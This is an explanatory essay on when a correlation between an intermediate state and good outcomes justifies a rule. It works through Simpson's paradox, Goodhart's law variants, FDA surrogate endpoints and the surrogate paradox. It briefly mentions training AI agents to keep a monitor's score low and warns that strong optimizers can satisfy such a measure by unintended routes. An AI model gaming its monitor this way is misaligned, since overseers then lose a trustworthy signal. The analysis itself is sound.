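# Choosing safety constraints from correlations between intermediate states and outcomes

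## What changes when an observed correlation becomes a rule

A correlation-derived constraint is a requirement to keep some measurable condition within a certain range, adopted because good results have tended to come with that range. A football coach notices that winning teams had the ball most of the time, and tells the players to keep it. A doctor notices that patients who recovered had a low reading on a blood test, and prescribes something to lower it. A developer of AI agents (software systems that carry out long tasks on their own) might notice that harmless runs mostly get a low score from an automated monitor, and train the agent to keep its score low. The evidence for such a rule comes from cases where nobody was enforcing the range, so the good results may or may not continue once somebody does.

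The *intermediate state*, S, is the measurable condition that arises between an action and its final result, such as a team's share of possession during a match. The *outcome* is the result that matters in itself, such as winning, surviving or avoiding harm. The simplest *constraint* sets a threshold c and permits only behaviour for which S is at or above c. *Enforcement* means making an agent satisfy the constraint, as opposed to observing cases that happened to satisfy it. A constraint is *binding* when the agent would have left the permitted range without it. An *optimizer* is anything that searches for behaviour that does well by some standard, such as a coach who wants to win or a training process that adjusts an AI model.

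### Seeing a state, setting it, and leaving the method open

Suppose a shop wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Its records may include times when the price was that high, but something caused the increase, perhaps a shortage, and also affected how customers behaved. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, uses this example to distinguish seeing from doing. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where x was observed, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone intervenes to set x.

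An observed correlation and the underlying causal effect can differ by any amount. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, consider two linearly related quantities that may both be influenced by an unmeasured third factor. Any correlation between them is compatible with a causal effect of any size, including no effect or one in the opposite direction. A factor that influences both the intermediate state and the outcome is a *confounder*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives the example that people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake with a headache, but sleeping in clothes makes no difference among people who drank the same amount the night before.

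"Setting" a state has a narrow meaning in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes intervening on a variable as overriding whatever normally fixes its value while leaving the processes behind the other variables alone. An optimizer required to get S above c may use any means that serves its goal, including means that disturb those other processes, unless someone has limited its methods. Observing cases where S is high, setting S high, and letting an optimizer choose how to make S high are therefore three different things.

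### A football example

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Half the teams in a pool are strong and half are weak. Strong teams have high possession in 80% of their matches, weak teams in 20%. A strong team wins 60% of its matches with high possession and 65% of those without. A weak team wins 20% and 25%. At either level of strength, then, holding the ball costs five percentage points. (Two sides share one ball, so picture every team playing opponents from outside the pool, to whom no rule applies.) Over 100 matches by strong teams and 100 by weak ones, the record looks like this:

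| | High possession | Lower possession | All matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong teams | 48 wins in 80 (60%) | 13 wins in 20 (65%) | 61 wins in 100 |
| Weak teams | 4 wins in 20 (20%) | 20 wins in 80 (25%) | 24 wins in 100 |
| Everyone | 52 wins in 100 (52%) | 33 wins in 100 (33%) | 85 wins in 200 (42.5%) |

Someone who sees only the bottom row finds that high-possession sides won 52% of the time and the others 33%, a gap of 19 points in favour of the ball. Both figures are weighted averages:

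- P(win | high possession) = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 48% + 4% = 52%
- P(win | lower possession) = 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 25% = 13% + 20% = 33%

The gap arises because strong teams played 80 of the 100 high-possession matches and only 20 of the others, so the comparison is mostly between strong teams and weak teams.

Now the league requires high possession of everybody, in every match. The rule makes nobody stronger. Strong teams play half of the high-possession matches, because they play half of all matches, and the weights become equal:

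- P(win | do(high possession)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 30% + 10% = 40%

The pool won 42.5% of its matches before the rule and wins 40% under it. The 40% comes from a calculation that Pearl and others call adjustment, which takes the win rate at each level of the confounder and weights it by that level's share of the whole population. By the same calculation, a ban on high possession would have raised the win rate to 45%.

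Counting only the matches that the rule changes gives the same result. Strong teams already had high possession in 80 of their 100 matches, so the rule changes the other 20. Their chance of winning falls by five percentage points in each, so they win one match fewer. The rule changes 80 of the weak teams' matches, and they win four fewer. Total wins fall from 85 to 80 in 200 matches. Weak teams lose most of these wins, although they had played only a fifth of the high-possession matches that made the rule look attractive.

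This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association points one way in every subgroup and the other way in the total. It can arise here only because strength is correlated with both possession and winning. If a coin flip had decided who played with high possession, the weights would have been equal from the start and the total would have shown the true five-point disadvantage.

Whether to split the data by a third factor depends on how that factor is causally related to possession and winning. In the same table, the rows for strong and weak teams could be relabelled "opponent tired" and "opponent stayed fresh" without changing any counts. If possession is what tires opponents, tiredness lies on the path from possession to winning. A rule that forces high possession would then tire the opponent in 80% of matches instead of 50%, and the win rate would rise from 42.5% to 52%, assuming nothing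 else influences both possession and winning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the paradox stresses that statistics alone give no basis for telling the two causal structures apart. The same records can support a rule that would lose five wins or one that would gain nineteen, and deciding between them requires causal knowledge from outside the table.

### The route of compliance

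The 40% figure for strong and weak teams assumes that a team forced to keep possession wins as often as a team of the same strength that would have had possession anyway. But the easiest way for a coach to satisfy the rule may be to have the defenders pass the ball among themselves. If strong teams win 50% of the matches in which the rule changes their play, and weak teams win 10%, then the strong teams' 20 changed matches produce 10 wins and the weak teams' 80 produce 8. Adding the 52 wins from unchanged matches gives 70 wins in 200, or 35%.

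The result could also go the other way. If coaches comply by pressing opponents hard and winning the ball back early, and this brings win rates of 70% and 35% in the changed matches, the total is 52 + 14 + 28 = 94 wins, or 47%. The original record contains none of these new win rates. Although the adjustment was correct, it did not establish what effect the rule would have once coaches chose their own *route of compliance*, the way an agent brings the intermediate state into the required range.

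Experiments do not automatically solve this problem. Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example using total cholesterol, which combines a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). In their example, a "medium" total can come from high HDL with low LDL, which carries a 10% risk of heart disease, or from low HDL with high LDL, which carries an 80% risk. The risk in the population as a whole is about 48%. The effect of an instruction to bring total cholesterol to medium therefore depends on the diet or drug used, which can cut the risk to a fifth of what it was or raise it sharply. A randomized trial of one drug would measure only that drug's effect and would not show that another drug might have a very different one.

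The way total cholesterol is changed doesn't always affect the risk, though. Spirtes and Scheines change the example so that the risk depends only on the total, at 10% for low, 30% for medium and 80% for high. Every way of reaching a medium total then gives a 30% risk, so a target for total cholesterol has the effect the correlation suggests. Real states probably lie somewhere between these cases. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* reports an argument by the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman that lowering body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, may have different effects on mortality when done by exercise than by liposuction.

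### Goodhart's law

Economists met this problem in monetary policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, a longtime Bank of England adviser, spoke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference about the new doctrine of controlling the economy through targets for the quantity of money. His talk included the now famous sentence "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He later described it as a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. In finance, the collapse happens because institutions can easily devise new types of assets, as a University of Cambridge page notes, and a rule about the old types then becomes less effective.

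An explainer from Lancaster University gives the example of policy-makers who want to slow population growth. They observe that wedding rings are correlated with marriage, and marriage with having children, so they restrict the sale of rings. The restriction doesn't work, because people still marry, and they have children whether or not they marry.

Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend to" collapse but gave no mechanism, so his sentence doesn't help us decide which ones will hold. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) try to fill that gap.

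### A threshold and four ways for it to fail

Goodhart's law applies to constraints too, although people usually invoke it against maximizing a measure. In the model that Manheim and Garrabrant use, a regulator cares about a goal G but lacks the knowledge to act on it directly, and so relies on a measure M. Each possible condition x of the system has values G(x) and M(x), and the regulator imposes a constraint by permitting x only if M(x) ≥ c. Here M corresponds to the intermediate state and G to the outcome. The threshold creates selection pressure even if nobody maximizes M, and that pressure increases as c rises.

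Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which such pressure can break the relationship between M and G. Sorting conditions by the threshold is enough to trigger the regressional and extremal mechanisms. The causal mechanism requires an intervention, and the adversarial one requires other agents.

Regressional effects come from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, conditions with a very high M will tend to have both a high G and a lucky error. When G and the error are independent, normally distributed around zero and have equal variance, a condition with an M of 4 has an expected G of 2. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The team will be tall, but predictably worse than the general trend between height and ability would suggest. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this isn't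 Goodhart's law, because if very tall players are still better on average than moderately tall ones, height remains as good a guide as before. For choosing constraints, the objection seems right in substance. Well-behaved noise makes a rule's results worse than expected, but it doesn't make the rule harmful, because a stricter threshold still selects for better outcomes on average.

Extremal effects appear when the threshold pushes the system outside the *observed range*, the combinations of states and behaviours in the data used to learn the correlation. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so a relationship between measured wind and damage that holds in ordinary weather can fail in a hurricane. Such failures can happen because the world changes at the boundary of the range, or because people fitted a simple curve to a short stretch of a more complicated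 one. Demski and Garrabrant consider this more alarming than noise, because the relationship can break abruptly and weak optimization may give no warning.

Causal effects arise when someone acts on the measure through a path that does not lead to the goal. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Forced possession in the football league is the same kind of mistake, and it shows why Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish sorting from intervening. If the league let everyone play as before and counted only matches with high possession, it would be left with 80 matches by strong teams for every 20 by weak ones, and a win rate of 52%. If it instead ordered every side to have high possession, the win rate would be 40%, even though the threshold and the confounder are the same.

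Adversarial effects involve agents with goals of their own. In the story that gave the "cobra effect" its name, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In the model, the agent finds a cause of the measure that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be constant, and manipulates it. The breeders wanted the money and did not object to the aim of reducing the number of snakes, but the authorities had not considered that people could comply by breeding them. Comments on the taxonomy describe this category as too broad, and Manheim replies that the 2018 paper had already described the adversarial case as less clear than the others and in need of more work.

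This sort of trouble may arise without hostility or even a second party. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a follow-up to the taxonomy, Manheim argues that causal mistakes become possible as soon as a system is allowed to act on a complicated environment in any way to reach a specified goal. In the systems deployed when Manheim wrote, humans typically chose the available actions with some understanding of their effects. That protection weakens as an agent gains more freedom to act.

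### Three positions on when to trust the rule

Few people would defend the rule in the football league once they had seen the whole table, but nobody has the whole table when choosing a rule. There are broadly three positions on what to do then. The first is that correlations between intermediate states and good outcomes are good enough to act on, at least until something better is available. The second is that a constraint needs evidence of cause before anyone enforces it. The third is that the choice depends on how strong the optimizer is, because a rule that works well under weak optimization may fail under strong optimization, whatever the evidence behind it.

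Much of the disagreement is about whether the state causes the outcome, and how sure one has to be of this before making a rule. The two may be correlated only because something else causes both. Medical statisticians face a similar question when deciding whether a trial can measure a laboratory value instead of survival, and they have formal criteria for it. Someone who would act on correlation can accept this distinction and still think that waiting for proof does more harm than the occasional bad rule.

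How an optimizer complies with a rule may also matter. If total cholesterol alone drives the risk, causal evidence is enough, and the optimizer can comply in any way it finds. If the two kinds of cholesterol have opposite effects on risk, a trial of one way of complying provides little evidence about the way an optimizer will find, so anyone who requires causal evidence should require more than a single successful experiment.

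How well a threshold works also depends on how strongly it is optimized against. Demski and Garrabrant suggest, as a rough ordering, that regressional effects appear first as optimization grows stronger, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones, so a test under weak pressure can miss the worst of them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law (2025)* studies mathematically what happens as a threshold rises, and separates cases in which the goal keeps improving from cases in which it falls towards its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously (2025)* summarizes earlier results showing that the outcome depends largely on the tails, meaning how common extreme values are. When the goal has a heavier tail than the error in the measure, raising the threshold keeps helping. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, a higher threshold first stops helping and can then make the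 outcome worse.

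## The case for acting on states that accompany good outcomes

Proof that a rule works comes only after enough people have died or recovered, and some of the people who wait for that proof would have benefited from the rule.

Medicine often faces this problem because many of its outcomes are slow to appear. *A Perspective on Biomarkers, Candidates for Surrogate End Points* notes that outcomes in chronic Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, may take years or decades to emerge. Instead of waiting, a trial can measure a *surrogate endpoint*, which stands in for the outcome that patients care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, points out that lowering blood pressure brings no immediate benefit but reduces the patient's chance of a stroke or heart attack later. Comparing deaths between treatments can also be hard, because some patients die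 of unrelated causes and others switch to a second treatment.

Rare outcomes also require very large trials. Suppose that 2% of patients would have a stroke or heart attack during a trial, and that a drug cuts this to 1.6%. Suppose the drug also lowers systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures in a reading) by 10 mm Hg, and that this pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mm Hg between patients. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16σ²/δ² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, where σ² is the variance of the measure and δ is the difference to detect.

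- Counting strokes and heart attacks: 16 × 0.018 × 0.982 / 0.004² ≈ 17,700 people per group
- Measuring blood pressure: 16 × 20² / 10² = 64 people per group

The delay matters as well as the cost. Ellenberg, writing about cancer and AIDS, warns that waiting for survival data may deprive current patients of better treatments, and weighs this against the risk of adopting treatments that don't help. Suppose a drug saves B lives a year if the surrogate is a good guide and causes H deaths a year if it isn't, and let p be the probability that the surrogate is a good guide. Using the drug while better evidence comes in does more good than harm on average when pB > (1 − p)H, which means p > H/(B + H). If B is 300 and H is 100, p only has to exceed 25%, which is far short of proof. This assumes that better evidence does come in and that someone withdraws the drug if the evidence is bad.

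Targeting a range that successful cases have reached also has the advantage of feasibility. The range is known to be attainable, and at least one way of reaching it is compatible with success. A threshold derived from theory has neither assurance. However, this evidence covers only the cases that reached the range. In the football league of the previous section, the record showed that high possession was compatible with winning mainly for strong teams, but the rule mostly changed how weak teams played.

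### The US regulator's table of surrogates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, relies on this reasoning every year. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* explains that US law recognizes two grades of surrogate. A marker that is "known to predict clinical benefit" can support traditional approval. One that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support *accelerated approval*, a faster route for drugs against serious conditions. This route dates from 1992, at the height of the AIDS epidemic. It lets the company sell the drug while running a confirmatory trial of the predicted benefit. If the company fails to run the trial, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

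Such a surrogate works much like a constraint for a drug company. The product has to move the measure far enough, and the company can search for any compound that does so and has a strong financial reason to find one.

The FDA first published its table of surrogate endpoints in 2018, as the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required, and updates it every six months. Each row lists a disease, a group of patients, a surrogate, the type of approval the surrogate can support and how the drug works. Blood pressure can support traditional approval for drugs against hypertension. A reduction in amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain, can support accelerated approval for antibodies against Alzheimer's disease. The FDA warns developers that it still judges each case separately. It leaves out any surrogate that supported an accelerated approval if later trials failed to show the expected benefit.

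The FDA's table of surrogate endpoints has a column for how the drug works, which partly addresses the problem that the way a target is met can affect whether the outcome is good. The main entries for high cholesterol list serum LDL cholesterol only with "lipid-lowering" drugs, and the table lists serum potassium as a treatment target for people with too much of it only with drugs that bind potassium. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) explains that the FDA writes "mechanism agnostic" when drugs can act on the relevant disease pathway in many different ways, as it does for blood pressure in hypertension. For bone density in men with osteoporosis, the FDA requires that the drug first be shown to be effective against new spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Bone density is then used to extend a result about fractures to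 another group of patients, which is a much smaller step than relying on it from the start.

Drug approvals based on surrogate endpoints are common. FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* puts them at 45% of new drugs approved between 2010 and 2012. AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* cites a review in which the share rose from 48% in 1995–1997 to 60% in 2015–2017, and another count in which it reached 94% for cancer drugs in 2020.

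### The argument for wider use

*Proxy Praxis*, published in December 2025 by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues for using surrogates more widely, provided they are well validated. Much of the argument is about which drugs companies choose to develop. Companies usually file patents near the time of discovery, so every extra year of trials leaves one less year of protected sales. Diseases that progress slowly therefore attract less investment, even when early treatment might do the most good.

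As evidence, the think tank cites 2015 research on cancer. The FDA relied on short-term surrogates in 92% of approvals for blood cancers and 53% of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The researchers estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7–23%. Blood cancers and solid tumours differ in other ways too, so the 112% gap alone is weak evidence that using surrogates increases investment. If the estimate is roughly right, though, waiting also harms patients whose drugs nobody tried to develop, and a comparison of approved drugs leaves them out.

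The Institute for Progress defends some surrogates but not all of them. It calls the 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, a years-long detour for the field. The FDA approved the drug because it cleared amyloid, although several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow cognitive decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned, and the drug later left the market. The think tank wants regulators to demand better evidence for old surrogates and make it easier for new ones to qualify.

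### Validating a surrogate across trials

The evidence it has in mind comes from many randomized trials taken together. For each trial i, researchers calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, sᵢ, and its effect on the final outcome, yᵢ. They then fit a line through the results:

yᵢ = a + b·sᵢ + errorᵢ

The slope b is how much the effect on the outcome changes for each unit of effect on the surrogate. The intercept a is the predicted effect on the outcome of a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate, so a value far from zero suggests that treatments also affect the outcome in other ways. R² is the share of the variation in yᵢ that the line explains, from 0 to 1. Statisticians can also use the line to work out how far a new drug must move the surrogate before they can confidently predict any benefit.

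A correlation across trials is stronger evidence than a correlation across patients. Suppose that fit people have low readings on some blood test and also live longer. Within any trial, patients with low readings will do better. Now suppose that five drugs lower the reading by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units, but none of them changes the death rate. The correlation across patients remains strong, but a line plotting deaths prevented against units lowered is flat across the five trials. If the drugs instead prevent 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 deaths per 1,000 patients, the line has a slope of half a death per unit, and a sixth drug that lowers the reading by 6 units should prevent about 3 deaths per 1,000.

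The difference arises because each trial assigns the drug at random. Fitness is therefore about equal in the two groups, and both sᵢ and yᵢ estimate what the drug caused. *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* calls these two kinds of evidence individual-level and trial-level surrogacy, and notes that researchers can measure the first within a single trial but need several trials for the second.

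However, nobody randomizes which drugs lower the reading most. Those drugs may also be newer, have other useful effects, or have been tested in healthier patients, so a confounder can return at the level of whole trials. The line also describes only the treatments in the data. The Institute for Progress gives the example of progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse. It predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer, where the drug bevacizumab won approval on this measure and lost that approval after later studies found no effect on survival.

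### Blood pressure

Blood pressure is the best-known success. Ettehad and colleagues combined 123 randomized trials with 613,815 participants, published between 1966 and 2015, each with at least 1,000 patient-years of follow-up per group. NIHR's *Lowering blood pressure reduces the risk of heart disease stroke and death*, a summary from Britain's National Institute for Health Research, gives most of the results. In the meta-regression, the reduction in risk was proportional to the reduction in pressure. Each 10 mm Hg off systolic pressure had these effects:

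| Outcome | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.87 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Major cardiovascular events | 0.80 | 0.77–0.83 |
| Stroke | 0.73 | 0.68–0.77 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.83 | 0.78–0.88 |
| Heart failure | 0.72 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Kidney failure | 0.95 | 0.84–1.07 |

A relative risk of 0.80 means 20% fewer events. The proportional benefit was similar whether trial participants started with higher or lower blood pressure, and smaller but still clear in people with diabetes or chronic kidney disease. For kidney failure, the interval includes 1, so the trials did not establish a benefit. A later paper, *How Much Lowering of Blood Pressure Is Required to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (Canoy, Nazarzadeh and colleagues, 2022), reports on individual data from 344,716 people in 48 trials, in which each 5 mm Hg reduction cut major cardiovascular events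 by 10%. Two such reductions would multiply the risk by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, almost the same as the 0.80 in the table.

The choice of drug made some difference. Ettehad and colleagues compared each of five drug classes with the other four combined. People on beta-blockers had 17% more major cardiovascular events and 24% more strokes than people on the other drugs. Calcium channel blockers were better than the rest at preventing strokes (10% fewer) but worse at preventing heart failure (17% more), while diuretics were best at preventing heart failure (19% fewer). So blood pressure doesn't reflect all of a treatment's important effects. NIHR nevertheless describes the five classes as largely similar in effectiveness, and a rule based only on lowering blood pressure would have worked well with any of them.

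However, researchers had to wait decades for outcomes to learn this. In all these trials, they lowered people's blood pressure and then counted the strokes and deaths, so the model case for relying on a surrogate is based on much more than a correlation between a state and good results. Defenders of surrogates can reply that researchers only had to wait once. Makers of new blood pressure drugs no longer need to show that their drugs reduce strokes, and every later patient benefits from the old trials.

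### How many surrogates have this evidence

Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments*, looked for similar evidence on 37 surrogates from the FDA's table, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of the 37, they found no published meta-analysis of clinical trials that related effects on the surrogate to effects on an outcome. According to Craven's *Study: Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses* (2024), 17 of those 22 belong to the traditional route, for which the law requires a surrogate "known to predict" benefit.

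For the other 15 surrogates, 54 meta-analyses covered 109 pairings of a surrogate with an outcome. A correlation coefficient or R² was available for 59 of these pairings. Wallach and colleagues classed a correlation of at least 0.85, or an R² of at least 0.72, as high strength, and only 10 of the 59 pairings had a result that high.

For the 22 surrogates, the lack of a meta-analysis seems to be a reason to do one, not evidence that the surrogate is wrong. The search covered published work, and *Confirming Hope*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that FDA officials have said they also consider evidence on disease mechanisms and their own analyses of trial data. Joseph Ross, the senior author of the Wallach study, told Craven that some surrogates are strong, such as a lung-function test for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and that the FDA should publish any further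 evidence it holds.

The reply works less well for the 59 pairings that researchers did measure. R² can be low even for a good surrogate if every drug in a class lowers the marker by about the same amount, which leaves little variation to explain, and small trials add noise. But a regulator still can't use a weak correlation to predict what the next drug will do. Results in cancer are no better. The FAS memo cites a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA, only one of which found a strong correlation between a surrogate and overall survival. It would be optimistic to assume that the untested surrogates will do much better.

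### Larger benefits in surrogate trials

In *Comparison of treatment effect sizes*, Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (2013) compared 84 randomized trials that had surrogate primary outcomes with 101 that had final ones. Six leading medical journals had published the trials in 2005 and 2006, and the two groups were matched by clinical area, type of patient, journal and year. The main comparison used the 134 trials that counted events. The average odds ratio was 0.51 in the surrogate trials, so treatment roughly halved the odds of a bad result, and 0.76 in the others. After adjustment for the trials' characteristics, the ratio between the two odds ratios was 1.46 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04). Of the surrogate trials, 62% reported a positive result, compared with 37% of the others.

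Part of the gap may arise because more of the surrogate trials took place at a single centre, and such trials tend to report larger effects. When Ciani and colleagues adjusted for this as well, the ratio fell to 1.28, and the interval, 0.96 to 1.72, was consistent with no difference. The two groups of trials also tested different treatments. Ciani, Manyara and colleagues later wrote in *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (2022) that the original finding showed surrogate trials overestimate health benefits by more than 40%, but the comparison cannot establish this.

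Even when a surrogate is sound, we should also expect treatment to affect it more than the final outcome. Ciani and colleagues suggest that this is because surrogates lie closer to the disease process. For example, a drug can lower blood pressure in most of the people who take it but prevent a stroke in only a few of them. It is a mistake to treat these effects as the same size, and a regression across trials corrects it by estimating the second from the first. Without that regression, a large effect on the surrogate gives little idea of how much patients will gain.

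Ciani and colleagues call complete failures of surrogates "relatively rare". They can still be serious, because a treatment can improve a surrogate and make the outcome worse, and small trials are bad at detecting this. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, warn that surrogate trials may give too little information about harms because they tend to be smaller and shorter. The blood pressure trial with 64 people per group would probably miss a side effect that killed one patient in 500. In the trial with 17,700 per group, the same side effect would be expected to kill about 35 treated patients.

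### Acting first and checking later

Accelerated approval is supposed to limit this risk by requiring a later trial. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* describes a 2025 study by Ian Liu and colleagues of how this works outside cancer. The FDA granted 206 accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2024, 50 of them for conditions other than cancer. By the time of the study, 19 of those 50 products had moved to regular approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 3, and 28 still had accelerated status. Nine of the 19 moved to regular approval based on clinical outcomes and 10 based on surrogates again, and 7 of the 19 used the same endpoint for both approvals.

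Some of those second surrogates may be better than the first. But repeating a trial with the same surrogate only confirms that the drug moves the surrogate, which the first trial already showed. Liu explained in an interview for Craven's *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (2025) that the FDA cannot ask for further trials once a product has regular approval, and that the manufacturer has little incentive to run one that might come out negative. In 2016, for example, the FDA gave accelerated approval to a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, that slightly raised levels of the protein dystrophin. It later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. When FAS published its memo, no completed study had confirmed a clinical benefit from any of the four drugs.

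The missing validation also takes a long time. Bone density is an unusually easy case, because decades of osteoporosis trials had already measured it alongside fractures. The project to qualify it for general use in such trials began in 2013 and needed no new trials, but the FDA did not accept the result until December 19, 2025. The Institute for Progress calls the present system the "worst of both worlds", because new surrogates must go through this process while old ones stay in use with little re-examination. FAS proposes that federal agencies pay for the missing meta-analyses and that the FDA publish the evidence for each surrogate and retire those that fail. Without reforms like these, the 25% threshold in the earlier calculation is too low, because a harmful drug may stay in use long after a proper check would have led to its removal.

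## The case for requiring evidence of cause

Statisticians who study causation have shown that a treatment can improve a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, even in a perfectly run randomized trial. They call this the *surrogate paradox*. It means that accelerated approval relies on an inference that can fail, namely that a drug should help patients if it improves the surrogate and patients with a better surrogate do better. On their view, a correlation between a state and an outcome is never enough to justify enforcing the state, because it leaves out the effects of enforcing it.

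In this notation, T is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for people who don't. For a constraint, T stands for whatever an agent does to comply. S is the state and Y is the outcome, and higher values of both are better.

### A better state and a worse outcome

Suppose an action raises the state by 10 units and each unit of the state adds 0.3 to the outcome. The action also lowers the outcome by 5 through a path that doesn't involve the state.

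- Effect through the state: 10 × 0.3 = +3
- Separate effect: −5
- Total effect on the outcome: 3 − 5 = −2

If an action changes the intermediate state by a, each unit of that change improves the outcome by b, and the action has a separate effect of c on the outcome, its total effect is ab + c. The action does harm whenever c is below −ab.

Records of cases in which nobody took the action would show the slope of 0.3 but not the side effect of 5. Each unit of S does cause the outcome to improve by 0.3, so even proof that the state causes the outcome would not have prevented the mistake. Another action might raise the state by the same 10 units without the side effect and improve the outcome by 3, but an optimizer that only has to raise the state would rank the two actions equally.

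Whether a stricter rule would help depends on how the side effect grows. If the rule requires 20 units and the side effect stays at −5, the total is 6 − 5 = +1. If the side effect doubles with the dose, the total is 6 − 10 = −4. With a fixed side effect, the break-even point is 5/0.3, or about 16.7 units. Statisticians use past trials to estimate a similar figure, the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts a real benefit. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) point out in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that it is of limited use when there is only one earlier study.

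### What the formal criteria rule out

Prentice's criterion, from 1989, is that treatment and outcome are independent once the surrogate is known:

P(Y | S, T = 1) = P(Y | S, T = 0)

This test requires that patients with the same reading do equally well whether or not they got the drug. The action in the example fails it, because at any given level of S the treated cases score 5 lower than untreated ones.

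The weakness is that patients with the same reading may differ in other ways. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* reports the objection that the criterion ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Comparing patients who happen to share a value of S can therefore give a different result from fixing S by experiment. A surrogate can also meet Prentice's criterion even when the treatment affects the outcomes of people whose surrogate it doesn't change. Frangakis and Rubin identified this gap in 2002, and Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) note it in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*.

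Frangakis and Rubin proposed *principal surrogacy* to close that gap. Each patient has two potential readings, S₀ without the treatment and S₁ with it, and two potential outcomes, Y₀ and Y₁. Among patients whose reading would be the same either way, the treatment must not change the distribution of outcomes:

P(Y₁ | S₀ = S₁ = s) = P(Y₀ | S₀ = S₁ = s) for every s

*Informed decision‐making* calls the underlying requirement *causal necessity*, meaning that the treatment can affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate. Researchers can't list the patients the criterion is about, those with S₀ = S₁, because nobody observes both values for the same patient. The harmful action above also meets the criterion. It raises everyone's state by 10 units, so no patient has S₀ = S₁ and the criterion can't be violated.

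Lauritzen's *strong surrogacy*, from 2004, excludes that action. Let Yₜₛ be the outcome a person would have if someone set both the treatment to t and the state to s. The state is a strong surrogate if the treatment no longer matters once the state is set:

Yₜₛ = Yₛ

All of the treatment's effect then passes through S, and c is zero. This standard is demanding, since any drug with a side effect on survival fails it, but meeting it still doesn't prevent the paradox.

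### The paradox in a randomized trial

A hypothetical trial randomly assigns 100 patients to a drug and another 100 to a placebo. Each patient's intermediate state is either low or high. Patients also differ in underlying health, which nobody measures. The unhealthiest have a low state with or without the drug, the healthiest have a high state either way, and the drug raises the state only in the group between them. A high state in itself lowers every patient's chance of recovery by ten percentage points, and the drug affects recovery only by raising the state.

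| Patients in each arm | Recoveries on placebo | Recoveries on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with a low state either way | 12 (30%) | 12 (30%) |
| 20 whose state the drug raises | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) |
| 40 with a high state either way | 32 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| All 100 | 56 | 54 |

The doctors see only readings and recoveries. On placebo, 80% of patients with a high state recover, compared with 40% of those with a low state. On the drug, 70% and 30% recover. In both arms, the recovery rate is 40 percentage points higher for patients with a high state. The drug raises the number of patients with a high state from 40 to 60 out of 100, but it reduces recoveries from 56 to 54.

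Randomization made the two arms equally healthy, so the comparison of 56 with 54 is fair. But nobody randomized the state itself, and within each arm the patients with high readings are still healthier than those with low readings. Underlying health is an unmeasured confounder of S and Y, as strength was in the football league. The state here is both a strong surrogate and a principal surrogate, but it fails Prentice's older criterion, because among patients with high readings 80% recover on placebo and only 70% on the drug.

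*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) showed that none of the three criteria prevents the paradox. With different recovery rates, the example satisfies all three and the paradox still occurs. Suppose 50% of the patients with a permanently low state recover, but 80% would if their state could be raised. Of those with a permanently high state, 40% recover, but only 10% would if their state were low. In the 20 patients whose state the drug raises, it lowers the recovery rate from 50% to 40%.

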